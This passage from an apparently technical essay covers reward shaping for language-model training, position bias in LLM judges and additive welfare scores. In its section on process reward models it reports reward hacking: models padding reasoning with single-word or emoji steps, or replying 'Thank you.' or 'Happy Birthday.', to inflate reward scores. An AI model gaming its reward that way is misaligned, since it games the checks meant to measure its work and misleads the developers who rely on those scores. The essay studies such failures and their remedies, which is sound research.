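The guarantee also doesn't cover how well a limited amount of training will work. In the LLaMA-7B experiment, another method divided the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. The model trained this way scored −0.43, worse than the one that received the whole reward at the end. RED still did better than the end-of-response reward when Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and corrected the total at the last token. But random noise tends to average out over many responses, whereas a reward model that consistently misjudges openings would mislead training in the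 same direction each time.

Later methods also require the total reward to stay the same. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes reward over segments of a model's reasoning under this requirement. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how that response compares with the others. *RREDCoT* points out that several variants of GRPO change the total, and so change which policy is best. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles several rewards at once and shifts each one towards the tokens most relevant to it. Its weights average 1 over a response, so they change only where the credit goes.

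### What the score of an unfinished response means

The main doubt about RED is that reward models learn from comparisons of finished responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to partial responses. The training loss never includes those scores, so they depend on how the network happens to generalize.

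This matters a great deal if we interpret the 0.5 as what "Yes" contributed, but less for training, because the shaping guarantee holds even for a bad potential.

Some evidence suggests that fragments' scores are informative. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found a correlation of 0.51 between the score after the first block of tokens and the final score, which rose to 0.97 by the third block. The test used one reward model and 50 prompts. Some rise is inevitable, because a longer fragment shares more of its text with the finished response. The correlations are also between the scores themselves, and accurate scores don't guarantee accurate differences.

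One could instead decide what a fragment's score should mean and train a model to give that score. Under one definition, it is the average final score of the responses that might follow. Under another, which *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes, it is the score of the best possible completion. The choice changes every token's credit. Suppose a model has written "Rome" in answer to a question about Italy's capital. Half the time it stops there and scores 4, and half the time it adds a mistake and scores 2. The fragment's average is 3 and its best completion scores 4:

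| Next move | Credit using the average | Credit using the best completion |
|---|---|---|
| stop | +1 | 0 |
| add the mistake | −1 | −2 |

If a partial text is scored by its best possible completion, no token can get a positive reward, because adding a token can only rule out completions. If the text is scored by the average over the model's completions, a token's reward depends on how much better the token is than what the model usually writes at that point, so the same token gets a smaller reward as the model improves.

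*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the averaging approach and tests whether the scores of fragments match the expected final score. When its model scores answers to the question about Italy, the score drops after the opening "It is" and jumps when "Rome" appears. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" after "Rome" lowers the score at first, but it partly recovers once the addition turns out to be true. In reasoning tasks, the corresponding quantity is the chance that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets its step scores this way.

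### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. If training rewards a language model with the sum of these scores, the model can increase its reward by writing more steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On a problem about finding the tenth term of a sequence, the model's first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or emoji, some of which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response earned a total of 146.42. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of test problems. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised that to 30.6%, but training with the step scores added to that reward lowered it to 11.2%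 after one pass through the data.

Each score measured the level a solution had reached after a step, not the gain from that step. To label the training data, the researchers counted a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing to a sound argument can pass that test. Summing positive levels favours longer responses, just as it favours longer patient histories.

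Moving the zero doesn't solve the problem, because if most steps score below zero, a model earns the most reward by writing as few as possible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reports of some models adding many correct but unnecessary steps and others writing extremely few, without better answers in either case. Rewarding only the steps before the first mistake can also encourage padding. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), crediting a smaller portion of those steps substantially reduced the number of steps written.

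### Subtracting successive scores or taking the worst

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps get no reward and poor ones get a negative reward. The second, Delta, rewards a step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets zero, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead values a response by its worst step.

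Suppose a response has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and the model then adds six empty steps that score 0.2 each.

| Rule | Total for four steps | Total with six empty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Worst step | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Only the sum rewards the padding.

Like shaping, Delta uses differences between scores, but it subtracts the later score from the earlier one instead of the reverse. The Delta rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to the score of step $k$, so training credits each step with its own score plus the reward for a correct answer. Training can therefore favor a step with a higher score over one that is more likely to lead to the right answer, and the shaping guarantee doesn't hold. This effect is limited because step scores can't exceed 1 and Gao and colleagues made a correct answer worth 5.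 A higher step score can make up for a drop of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of success.

In the experiments, training with clipping and Delta together gave 31.4% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 30.6% for rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models, the combination changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models gave their most probable answers. So the remedies stopped the collapse, but step scores improved accuracy little when a reliable check of the final answer was already in use.

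Cheng and colleagues' rule gives every step up to the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and gives later steps nothing. To fit this into ordinary training code, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

With a small $T$, such as the $T=0.1$ used in the paper, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. This weighting replaces the sum with a different objective, so it isn't shaping either. It also gives almost no credit for improving a step unless that step has the lowest score.

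Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, where it had averaged 39.5% before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25 and the average fell to around 30%. In one example, summing made the model's planning steps more likely and its attempts to solve the problem less likely, so it was learning to plan without solving anything. Training with the worst-step rule stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. They report an average of 49.3% for this rule, but the five results they list average 48.3%, the same as for training on checked answers alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

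The worst-step rule only delayed exploitation of the process reward model. At training step 270, its scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The language model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The process reward model scored such steps highly because it processes text from left to right, so its scores can't account for the missing solution. Checking answers helped because the check covered the finished response.

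### Differences in the chance of success

Methods from 2026 more often base credit on how an action changes the chance that the whole task succeeds. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, where the only reward comes at the end. In one household task, an agent must heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent opens the closed cabinet but later wanders off. In another, it is already at the cabinet when it gives the useless command to go there. Because both attempts fail, methods that judge an action by the outcome of its own attempt give the same credit to opening the cabinet as to the useless command.

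PGPO samples several attempts at each task and groups the moments when agents saw exactly the same text. Each group is treated as one situation, and its potential is the average return over all visits to it. If visits to the closed cabinet lead to success 40% of the time and visits to the open one 70%, opening it earns a reward of 0.3, even in an attempt that fails. The useless command earns 0.

PGPO standardizes this difference across actions from the same situation, weights the result more heavily on tasks where the agent usually fails, and adds it to the credit from an earlier method, GiGPO. It doesn't use the difference itself as a reward, and Zheng and colleagues state that the guarantee of shaping doesn't apply. Standardizing also discards the size of each difference. Two actions that lead to situations worth 0.50 and 0.51 get credits of about −1 and +1, the same as two that lead to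 situations worth 0.1 and 0.9.

The method relies on average success to estimate the value of a situation, so the difference in scores estimates how much an action helped. Errors therefore matter more than in shaping, since a few lucky attempts that passed through the next situation can give an action the wrong credit. Consistent with this concern, the standardized differences alone gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 80.3% success on familiar kinds of household tasks, compared with 89.7% for the outcome-based step credit alone. Adding the two without the weighting gave 87.6%, and only the weighted combination beat the step credit alone, at 93.0%. The same model completed 75.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 71.5% for the best competing method, but on unfamiliar household tasks Zheng and colleagues report 88.7%, compared with 90.2% for that method.

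In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure what an agent has already achieved instead of its chance of success. For each task, they write a list of milestones from the task description and one successful attempt by an expert, and number them from 0 to 1. A language model, without further training, then judges which milestone the agent has reached. The model they used placed 86.7% of situations correctly in household tasks and 70.0% in simulated science experiments.

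The reward for each step is the discounted difference between these numbers plus the reward for finishing the task, as in shaping. But when Zhao and colleagues add up later rewards to credit an action, they multiply the discount $\gamma$ by a second factor $\rho$, which can be below 1. The potentials between the first and last states then no longer cancel, and the guarantee fails, as the paper acknowledges. For example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, suppose one attempt's potential rises from 0 to 0.75 on the first step, and the attempt then stalls and fails. Its first action gets a credit of 0.75. Another attempt makes no progress for two steps and then finishes the task, which raises its potential by 1 and earns a task reward of 1. Its first action gets only $0.25\times2=0.5$. With $\rho=1$ the credits would be 0.75 and 2, but the guarantee still wouldn't strictly hold, because a failed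 attempt keeps the potential of its final state.

The method beat GRPO for all three models in both environments, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and 5.1 on average. However, GRPO used neither the milestones nor separate credit for each step, so the comparison doesn't show whether departing from shaping helped.

A proof checker can judge steps more reliably than a language model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks each command, or tactic, in a formal proof. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onward score −0.1. Training subtracts the problem's average success rate from each score and applies the result to the first token of the tactic, alongside the usual credit for the whole proof.

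These are step scores, not differences, but Kim and Yun relate them to shaping. Their ideal potential is the chance that a partial proof will lead to a valid proof, which rises with each sound tactic and drops to zero at the first error. They also show that the scores within any single proof are differences of some potential. That is true of any list of numbers, but shaping needs one potential for all proofs. Suppose one attempt at a theorem succeeds in four tactics, for a total of 4, and another fails at the third of four tactics, for a total of −0.3. If the potential is zero at the end of both attempts, it must be −4 at the start of the first and 0.3 at the start of the second, even though both start from the same state. The method therefore uses the idea of shaping without its guarantee, which Kim and Yun do not claim.

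With 64 attempts per problem, their model proved 59.2% of the theorems in one benchmark, compared with 57.9% after training on whole-proof success alone and 56.7% before either kind of training. On a second, harder benchmark, all three figures were about 19%. In one failed proof they analyzed, for a problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine particular pairs of numbers into the equation and then called an automatic procedure that couldn't handle the problem. Lean accepted every substitution, so each one scored the same as a useful step would have in that failed proof, although none brought the proof closer to completion.

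## When order changes the score

"Order" can mean three things when people add up welfare scores. The first is the order in which someone adds goods in a calculation, such as the nurse before medicine A. This order can't affect the total as long as each combination of goods has one score. The second is the order in which a judge sees two options. Swapping the options changes neither of them, so a judge whose verdict changes has made a mistake, unless the two are equally good and the judge had to pick one. The third is the order in which events happen to someone, and changing that might make the person's life better or worse.

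### Position bias in language-model judges

A judge has position bias if it favours an option because of where the option appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. On a widely used set of general questions, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen almost always made the same choice when shown a pair again in the same order, so repeating a question that way doesn't reveal the bias.

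Swapping the order of the answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs, and on 17% in a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers.

A judge's bias can change with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the least biased judges in Norman and colleagues' tests, at 0.4 points. But *Tampered ML* (2026), which asked models to tell original machine-learning papers from copies with a planted flaw, found one of the most visible position effects in Opus 4.6. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8% of its model's verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second statement in the first study but had almost no overall lean in the other, because the changes in its verdicts cancelled out.

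The layout of the prompt can also affect which answer a judge prefers. When Zarei and colleagues asked four judges to compare summaries of news articles, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article.

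### What averaging over both positions repairs

The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, analyse this with a Bradley-Terry model that includes a lean $b$ towards the first position:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = s_i - s_j \pm b$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing $i$, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two scores. The sign is plus when $i$ comes first and minus when it comes second. Suppose $b=2$:

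| True gap | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

Averaging puts the better option ahead in both rows, but it shrinks the gaps by about half, and the gaps no longer add up. Two successive steps with a true gap of 1 each would appear to gain 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, while comparing the two ends directly would give 1.05. Cai and colleagues prove that when the judge has a lean, averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of scores, even if the judge's underlying preferences do. The best fit may still be close, especially if the lean is small.

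Averaging the log-odds instead avoids the problem. In the first row they are 3 and −1, which average to 1, and in the second they are 4 and 0, which average to 2. This works even if the lean differs from pair to pair, as long as it shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders.

However, a strong lean can leave too little information to recover the gap. With a true gap of 1 and a lean of 6, the judge picks the better option 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 0.7% of the time when it comes second. If a researcher asks ten times in each order, the judge has a 93% chance of picking the first position all 20 times. The average is then exactly 50%, which looks like a tie. Averaging log-odds doesn't help, because the log-odds of an observed 100% are infinite.

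Researchers can also estimate the lean as a separate quantity. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this when inferring how much models would pay for features of a product. It found little or no position effect in GPT-4o, but Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so its choices gave no information about the features. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that position bias is unusually easy to estimate because a researcher can change the order while keeping the pair the same. Researchers can't use this method to separate a bias towards some property of the items from the judge's view of their quality.

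### The dispute over fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of each pair of options when they fitted utilities to language models' choices. Critics objected that an option's position sometimes affects the answer more than its content does, and that the favoured position can vary from question to question. Averaging hides this, because a pair where position alone determines the answer ends up at 50%, just like a pair of equally preferred options.

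Mantas Mazeika, the first author, replied that models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference when they are forced to choose. An appendix to the paper gives the evidence. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also produced utilities that better predicted choices held out from the fit. When a model was unsure, it usually favoured one letter, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

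The car example shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the content of the options. But a model with a real preference and a stronger lean towards A would give the same answers. If it valued the car at $4,000, for instance, it could still answer "A" both times when offered $3,000. The improved predictions don't show what causes the lean either, because averaging would remove much of it from the data whatever the cause.

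A better test is to let the model answer "equal". If models pick a position as a substitute for "equal", they should switch to "equal" when they can, and their verdicts should stop depending on order. Zarei and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. When they offered "equal" as an answer, fewer verdicts reversed in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often answered "equal" in one order and chose a winner in the other, so total disagreement between orders rose in six of the eight. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "equal", and in the article-first layout its reversals rose from 53% to 70% of pairs.

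*Tampered ML* offers a different explanation for some order effects. When a model picked the original paper in only one order, its reasons for that choice usually identified the planted flaw in the other paper (92% of the time for Opus 4.6). In those cases the model had found a real difference between the papers, but its choice still depended on the order.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that a model can average 50% across the two orders because it keeps choosing the same letter. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and measured how often a model mostly chose the same letter in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 61% of the dilemmas when accessed through a command-line tool, 39% when accessed directly and 22% when allowed to reason first. A model choosing at random would do so on about 34%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100% to 22% once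 it could reason, and its choices favored one option much more strongly. Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given after reasoning as the models' true values, and reasoning may create a preference. Even so, the averages without reasoning were not evidence that the models valued the two options equally.

Mazeika's explanation may be right for many pairs. If so, the models have fewer definite preferences than their forced choices suggest. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values, and they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when models can say they are indifferent.

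Averaging therefore corrects a ranking for a consistent lean, but it can't show whether a score difference near zero is a real tie or a small gain hidden by the lean. Won and colleagues recommend reporting both the averaged results and how often each model sticks to one position.

### Adding a milder stretch of pain

It is less clear whether an effect of order is a mistake when it involves events in a life. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students went through two painful trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which is still painful. Half did the short trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 students chose the long one. Among those who had reported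 less pain towards the end of the long trial, about 80% chose it.

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. If we add up how bad each moment feels, the last 30 seconds have a negative marginal value. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to the students' choices would make that value positive, at $\ln(22/10)\approx+0.79$. An agent rewarded for raising that score would have a reason to prolong the pain.

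Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by arguing that remembered pain depends mainly on the worst moment and the last one, and hardly at all on duration. On this account, the students' choices are a poor guide to how much they suffered, so the experiment doesn't show that a milder ending made the experience better. The experiment also didn't reverse the order of the two stretches, so it is evidence about endings more than about order in general.

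### Preferring things to improve

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked people when they would want to have restaurant dinners. Among those who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But if they were having both dinners, a month apart, 57% wanted the Greek one first. So at least 37% wanted the French dinner sooner on its own but later as part of a pair.

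These answers don't fit a sum in which each month has a fixed weight. Someone who wants a single good dinner sooner gives the first month more weight, so they should also put the better of two dinners in that month.

In another question, people chose whether to have a French dinner on the first or second of three weekends. When they would eat at home on the other two weekends, 84% chose the second. When both plans ended with a lobster dinner on the third weekend, only 46% did. The lobster dinner is the same in both plans, so it would cancel out of any difference between sums. People seemed to want to spread out their treats as well as save the best for last.

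A sum might still work if it included more than the dinners. Someone who eats at the Greek restaurant first can look forward to the French one for another month, and avoids the disappointment of following a better meal with a worse one. Anticipation and disappointment happen at particular times, so they could have their own scores.

### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that adding up all the good in each moment of a life doesn't fully measure how good the life is. He imagines one life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and contentment, and another that begins happily and declines into misery. Even if both lives contain the same total momentary well-being, he expects most of us to think the improving life is better.

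Velleman thinks the order of events matters because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not because an upward slope is good in itself. In one of his examples, someone has ten unhappy years of marriage. In one version, the couple work through their troubles and become happy. In the other, they divorce and the person becomes just as happy with someone else. The moments may be equally good in both versions, but the bad years are the foundation of the later happiness in the first and simply a loss in the second. Velleman concludes that the value of a life isn't determined by how well it goes at each moment.

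Fred Feldman, who defends hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), replies that the difference comes from later goods. People whose lives have improved tend to take pleasure in the improvement, and people in decline tend to be pained by what they have lost. If so, the improving life contains more pleasure in its later years, and the two sums were never equal. Likewise, the couple who saved their marriage can enjoy having saved it.

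Velleman can answer that he has stipulated equal sums, with these pleasures already included. The disagreement is then about whether we can imagine such a pair of lives, or whether our preference for the improving one still reflects the extra happiness that would normally come with it. A learned score can't settle this, because judges who read the two life stories will probably also associate improvement with extra happiness. A model trained on their choices may therefore score the improving life higher whichever philosopher is right.

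### Letting the state record the history

Whoever is right, a score can depend on the order of events and still give differences that add up, as long as the state includes the history. Let $x$ be a course of physiotherapy and $y$ a walking holiday, and suppose a model gives these scores:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| $x$ | 2 |
| $y$ | 3 |
| $x$ then $y$ | 8 |
| $y$ then $x$ | 4 |

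If the state records only that the patient has had both $x$ and $y$, it has no single score, because the gains total 2 + 6 = 8 along one route and 3 + 1 = 4 along the other. Going out by one route and back by the other therefore ends 4 away from the starting score. If "$x$ then $y$" and "$y$ then $x$" are separate states, each has its own score, and the gains along each route add up to that score as before.

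But physiotherapy no longer has one marginal value. It adds 2 for a patient who has had nothing and 1 for a patient back from the holiday. For a patient who is going on the holiday anyway, having physiotherapy first adds 8 − 3 = 5, of which 2 comes when she has the physiotherapy and 3 during the holiday. The order effect is the 4 points gained by moving the physiotherapy from after the holiday to before it, which adds no new event to her life.

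Recording histories also makes path independence less useful as a check. Different orders of events now always lead to different states, so their gains can't be inconsistent, however arbitrary the scores are. The number of states also grows quickly. Ten events that can each happen at most once form 1,024 combinations but nearly 10 million histories, so a model must estimate almost all of the scores from a few examples.

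The state needs to include only the parts of the history that affect the score. If the score depends on the worst moment and the latest one, two numbers are enough. Potential-based shaping also works with histories, and RED's token rewards already use them because each state is the whole text so far.

The same device could hide position bias by giving "X listed first" and "X listed second" separate scores. The differences would then add up, but part of each difference would measure the judge's error rather than anything about X.

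## When a good adds the same amount in any company

Even when the order of events makes no difference, the amount a good adds may depend on which other goods are present. In the medicine table, A adds 4, 7 or 1 depending on what the patient already has. That can't happen when scores are additive, meaning each good adds the same amount whatever other goods are present.

### Complements and substitutes

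The interaction between two goods is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains:

$$I(A,B)=W(AB)-W(A)-W(B)+W(\text{nothing})$$

For medicine A and the nurse, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. Each raises the other's gain by 3, A's from 4 to 7 and the nurse's from 1 to 4. Goods with a positive interaction are complements, and goods with a negative one are substitutes. The nurse and C are also complements, at +3, while A and C are substitutes, at −3. The last term in the sum, here 0, keeps the interaction from depending on where the scale's zero is set. Without it, adding 10 to every score would lower every interaction by 10.

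A quick test of additivity is to compare the sum of the separate scores with the score of everything together, but goods that interact can pass it. In the medicine table, 4 + 1 + 4 equals the combined score of 9 only because the interactions cancel. The three pairwise interactions sum to +3, and a further −3 appears only when all three goods are present. Because of this three-way term, the interaction between two goods depends on whether the third is present. For a patient who already has C, medicine A adds 1, the nurse adds 4 and both together add 5, so A and the nurse no longer interact.

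A proper test of additivity checks every combination of goods. Three goods have eight combinations, including none of them. If the scores are additive, the score for no goods and the scores for each good alone determine the other four. With ten goods, 11 scores determine the other 1,013.

Additivity is also closely connected to path independence. In the earlier loop, where the patient got A and then the nurse and lost them in the same order, the gains of +4, +4, −7 and −1 sum to zero. But A's own gains sum to −3 and the nurse's to +3. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, prove that every good's own gains are independent of the route only if the scores are additive.

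### What addition requires of an order

Additivity also restricts how a judge can rank situations. If every good adds a fixed amount, whatever two situations have in common adds the same to both, so it can't affect which is better. This condition is called independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give the example of gourmets who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Adding fixed scores for wines and dishes can't reproduce those preferences.

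Independence allows diminishing returns. In another of their examples, someone prefers three pairs of pants to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. No fixed value per garment fits both choices. Adding values across the two kinds of clothing still explains both if three pairs of pants are worth 4, six pairs 5 and three jackets 3.

Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame failures of independence on a poor choice of attributes. We can instead describe the medicine table by how well the patient's treatment works and whether she has company. Suppose treatment is worth 4 with one medicine taken carelessly, 5 with two taken carelessly, 7 with one taken properly and 8 with two taken properly, and the nurse's company is worth 1. Adding the values for treatment and company then gives every score in the table. But medicine A still has no fixed value, because how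 much it improves the treatment depends on the nurse and on C.

Independence is necessary for additivity but not always sufficient. Suppose a patient can have a strong, medium or weak dose of a medicine, and a nurse who comes daily, weekly or never. A judge ranks the nine combinations from 1, the best, to 9. The pattern is Bouyssou and Pirlot's:

| | Nurse daily | Nurse weekly | No nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
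| Strong dose | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium dose | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Weak dose | 6 | 7 | 9 |

A stronger dose is better in every column and more nursing is better in every row, so independence holds. Now suppose that each dose and each amount of nursing has its own score, and that the scores add up. The judge puts weak and weekly (7) ahead of medium and none (8), and medium and daily (2) ahead of strong and weekly (3):

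$$\text{weak}+\text{weekly}>\text{medium}+\text{none}$$
$$\text{medium}+\text{daily}>\text{strong}+\text{weekly}$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling "medium" and "weekly" from both sides gives weak + daily > strong + none. But the judge ranked strong + none 4th and weak + daily 6th, so no additive scores can reproduce the ranking.

Cancellation conditions rule out contradictions like this one. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, worked out when such conditions guarantee additive scores. For two attributes, the main one beyond independence is the Thomsen condition:

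$$(x_1,x_2)\sim(y_1,y_2)\ \text{ and }\ (y_1,z_2)\sim(z_1,x_2)\ \text{ imply }\ (x_1,z_2)\sim(z_1,y_2)$$

where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". If scores add up, each statement is an equation, and adding the first two makes $y_1$ and $x_2$ cancel. Given a consistent ranking, independence, the Thomsen condition and some technical assumptions, additive scores exist, and they form interval scales with a common unit. With three or more attributes that matter, independence for every group of attributes makes the Thomsen condition unnecessary.

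We can build an interval scale from a ranking alone by using one attribute to measure the other. Suppose a patient considers two hours of company without a painkiller exactly as good as a painkiller without company. We assign each a value of 1. If she also considers five hours without the painkiller exactly as good as two hours with it, the extra three hours are worth 1 too, so five hours are worth 2. She doesn't have to compare gains or gamble. However, the method requires exact matches, and Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that an error in the first match carries over into the later values.

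Exact matches are rare when there are only a few situations to compare. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, no finite list of cancellation conditions is enough to guarantee additive scores for finite sets of every size. For any particular set, though, a linear program can check whether additive scores exist.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Suppose a model scores having neither good at 1, A alone at 2, B alone at 4 and both together at 8. A adds 1 on its own and 4 when B is present, so the interaction is +3. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3 without changing their ranking. A now always adds 1, B always adds 2, and the interaction is zero.

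This matters for learned scores because people report them on several scales. Suppose two goods each add 1 to a Bradley-Terry score, whatever else is present. If we instead report how often judges prefer each situation to having neither good, the rate is 73% for either good alone and 88% for both. The first good raises the rate by 23 percentage points, from 50%, and the second raises it by only 15. The goods look like substitutes on this scale only because the logistic curve flattens as scores rise.

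No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the medicine table additive. A scores higher than the nurse, 4 to 1, but A with C scores lower than the nurse with C, 5 to 8. Any such rescaling would keep both results, whereas in an additive table, adding C to both options would not change which one scores higher.

With only two goods, each either present or absent, if each good's effect has the same sign with and without the other, the scores can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that each good adds the same amount in both cases. So if a kind remark and a correct answer both always help, a positive interaction between their scores could come entirely from the choice of scale. To show that the two reinforce each other, a researcher needs evidence that the sizes of the score differences are meaningful.

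### What the logarithm does to differences

If the differences do mean something, taking logarithms destroys that meaning. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, developed a theory of scores that represent the sizes of improvements as well as the order of situations. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain the theory as an argument between its two authors, and give an example about health. With consumption held fixed, the value of a life in their example is proportional to

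$$q\sqrt{l}$$

where $q$ is the quality of health, from 0.2 to 1, and $l$ is the number of years. Raising quality from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.8 to a life of 4 years and 2 to a life of 25 years. The logarithm, $\ln q+\tfrac12\ln l$, ranks all lives the same way, but on that scale the same improvement adds 1.1 to both. On the original scale, the midpoint between qualities of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, while on the logarithmic scale it is about 0.45.

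A ranking of lives isn't enough to choose between the two scales. If the person thinks better health is a bigger improvement in a longer life, only the original scale represents her view.

Smith and Dyer describe how analysts go wrong by mixing the scales. An analyst asks her for the midpoint of each attribute, gets answers that reflect the original scale, and adds the results. If the analyst scales $q$ and $\sqrt{l}$ to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, one year in perfect health scores 0.57 and 50 years at a quality of 0.2 score 0.5. But she values the 50 years more, at 1.41 to 1. The sum doesn't represent her improvements or her ranking.

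Independence therefore isn't enough to justify adding scores whose differences matter. Dyer and Sarin's theory also requires difference independence, which means a given improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the levels of the others. The health example satisfies independence but not difference independence.

Smith suggests avoiding these comparisons of improvements by pricing each attribute in money. For example, a doctor choosing between jobs might accept \$20,000 less a year to live in Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor. Dyer replies that adding up such prices assumes she would give up the same amount at any salary, which reintroduces difference independence. If she would pay more for a good location when she earns more, a sum of fixed prices will misrepresent her preferences.

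Some people doubt that comparing improvements makes sense. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that he would answer such a question by asking what it meant. Anyone who shares this doubt can still rank combinations of goods, but can't treat the interaction of +3 in the 1, 2, 4, 8 example as a fact about the patient. A developer who uses score differences as rewards can't remain neutral, because a reward of 1 for adding A trains a model differently than a reward of 4 for adding it.

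### Models that allow some interactions

Few sets of goods are perfectly additive, but scoring every combination separately is rarely practical. Generalized additive utilities are a compromise that adds up scores for small groups of goods, which can overlap. With ten goods, a full table has 1,024 scores, while a model that allows an interaction between every pair has only 56 numbers to estimate: one for having nothing, ten for single goods and 45 for pairs. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) builds on work Peter Fishburn did on these models decades earlier.

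The medicine table doesn't fit a model with only pairs, because its three-way term is −3. Adding the separate gains and the pairwise interactions predicts 12 for all three goods instead of 9. But suppose the patient could have a walking frame instead of C, and that the nurse helps her use both the frame and medicine A. If the frame and the medicine don't affect each other, the total score is

$$f(\text{medicine},\text{nurse})+g(\text{nurse},\text{frame})$$

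Neither $f$ nor $g$ has a fixed meaning as a welfare score, because the nurse belongs to both. Adding 100 to $f$ and subtracting 100 from $g$ whenever the nurse is present would leave every total the same. The medicine appears only in $f$, so its gain would also stay the same, but the nurse's gain within $f$ would be arbitrary. Braziunas and Boutilier fix this by choosing a reference situation, such as having nothing, and subtracting what was counted in earlier groups. If $f$ includes what the nurse adds on her own, $g$ includes only what the frame adds, both on its own and through its interaction with her.

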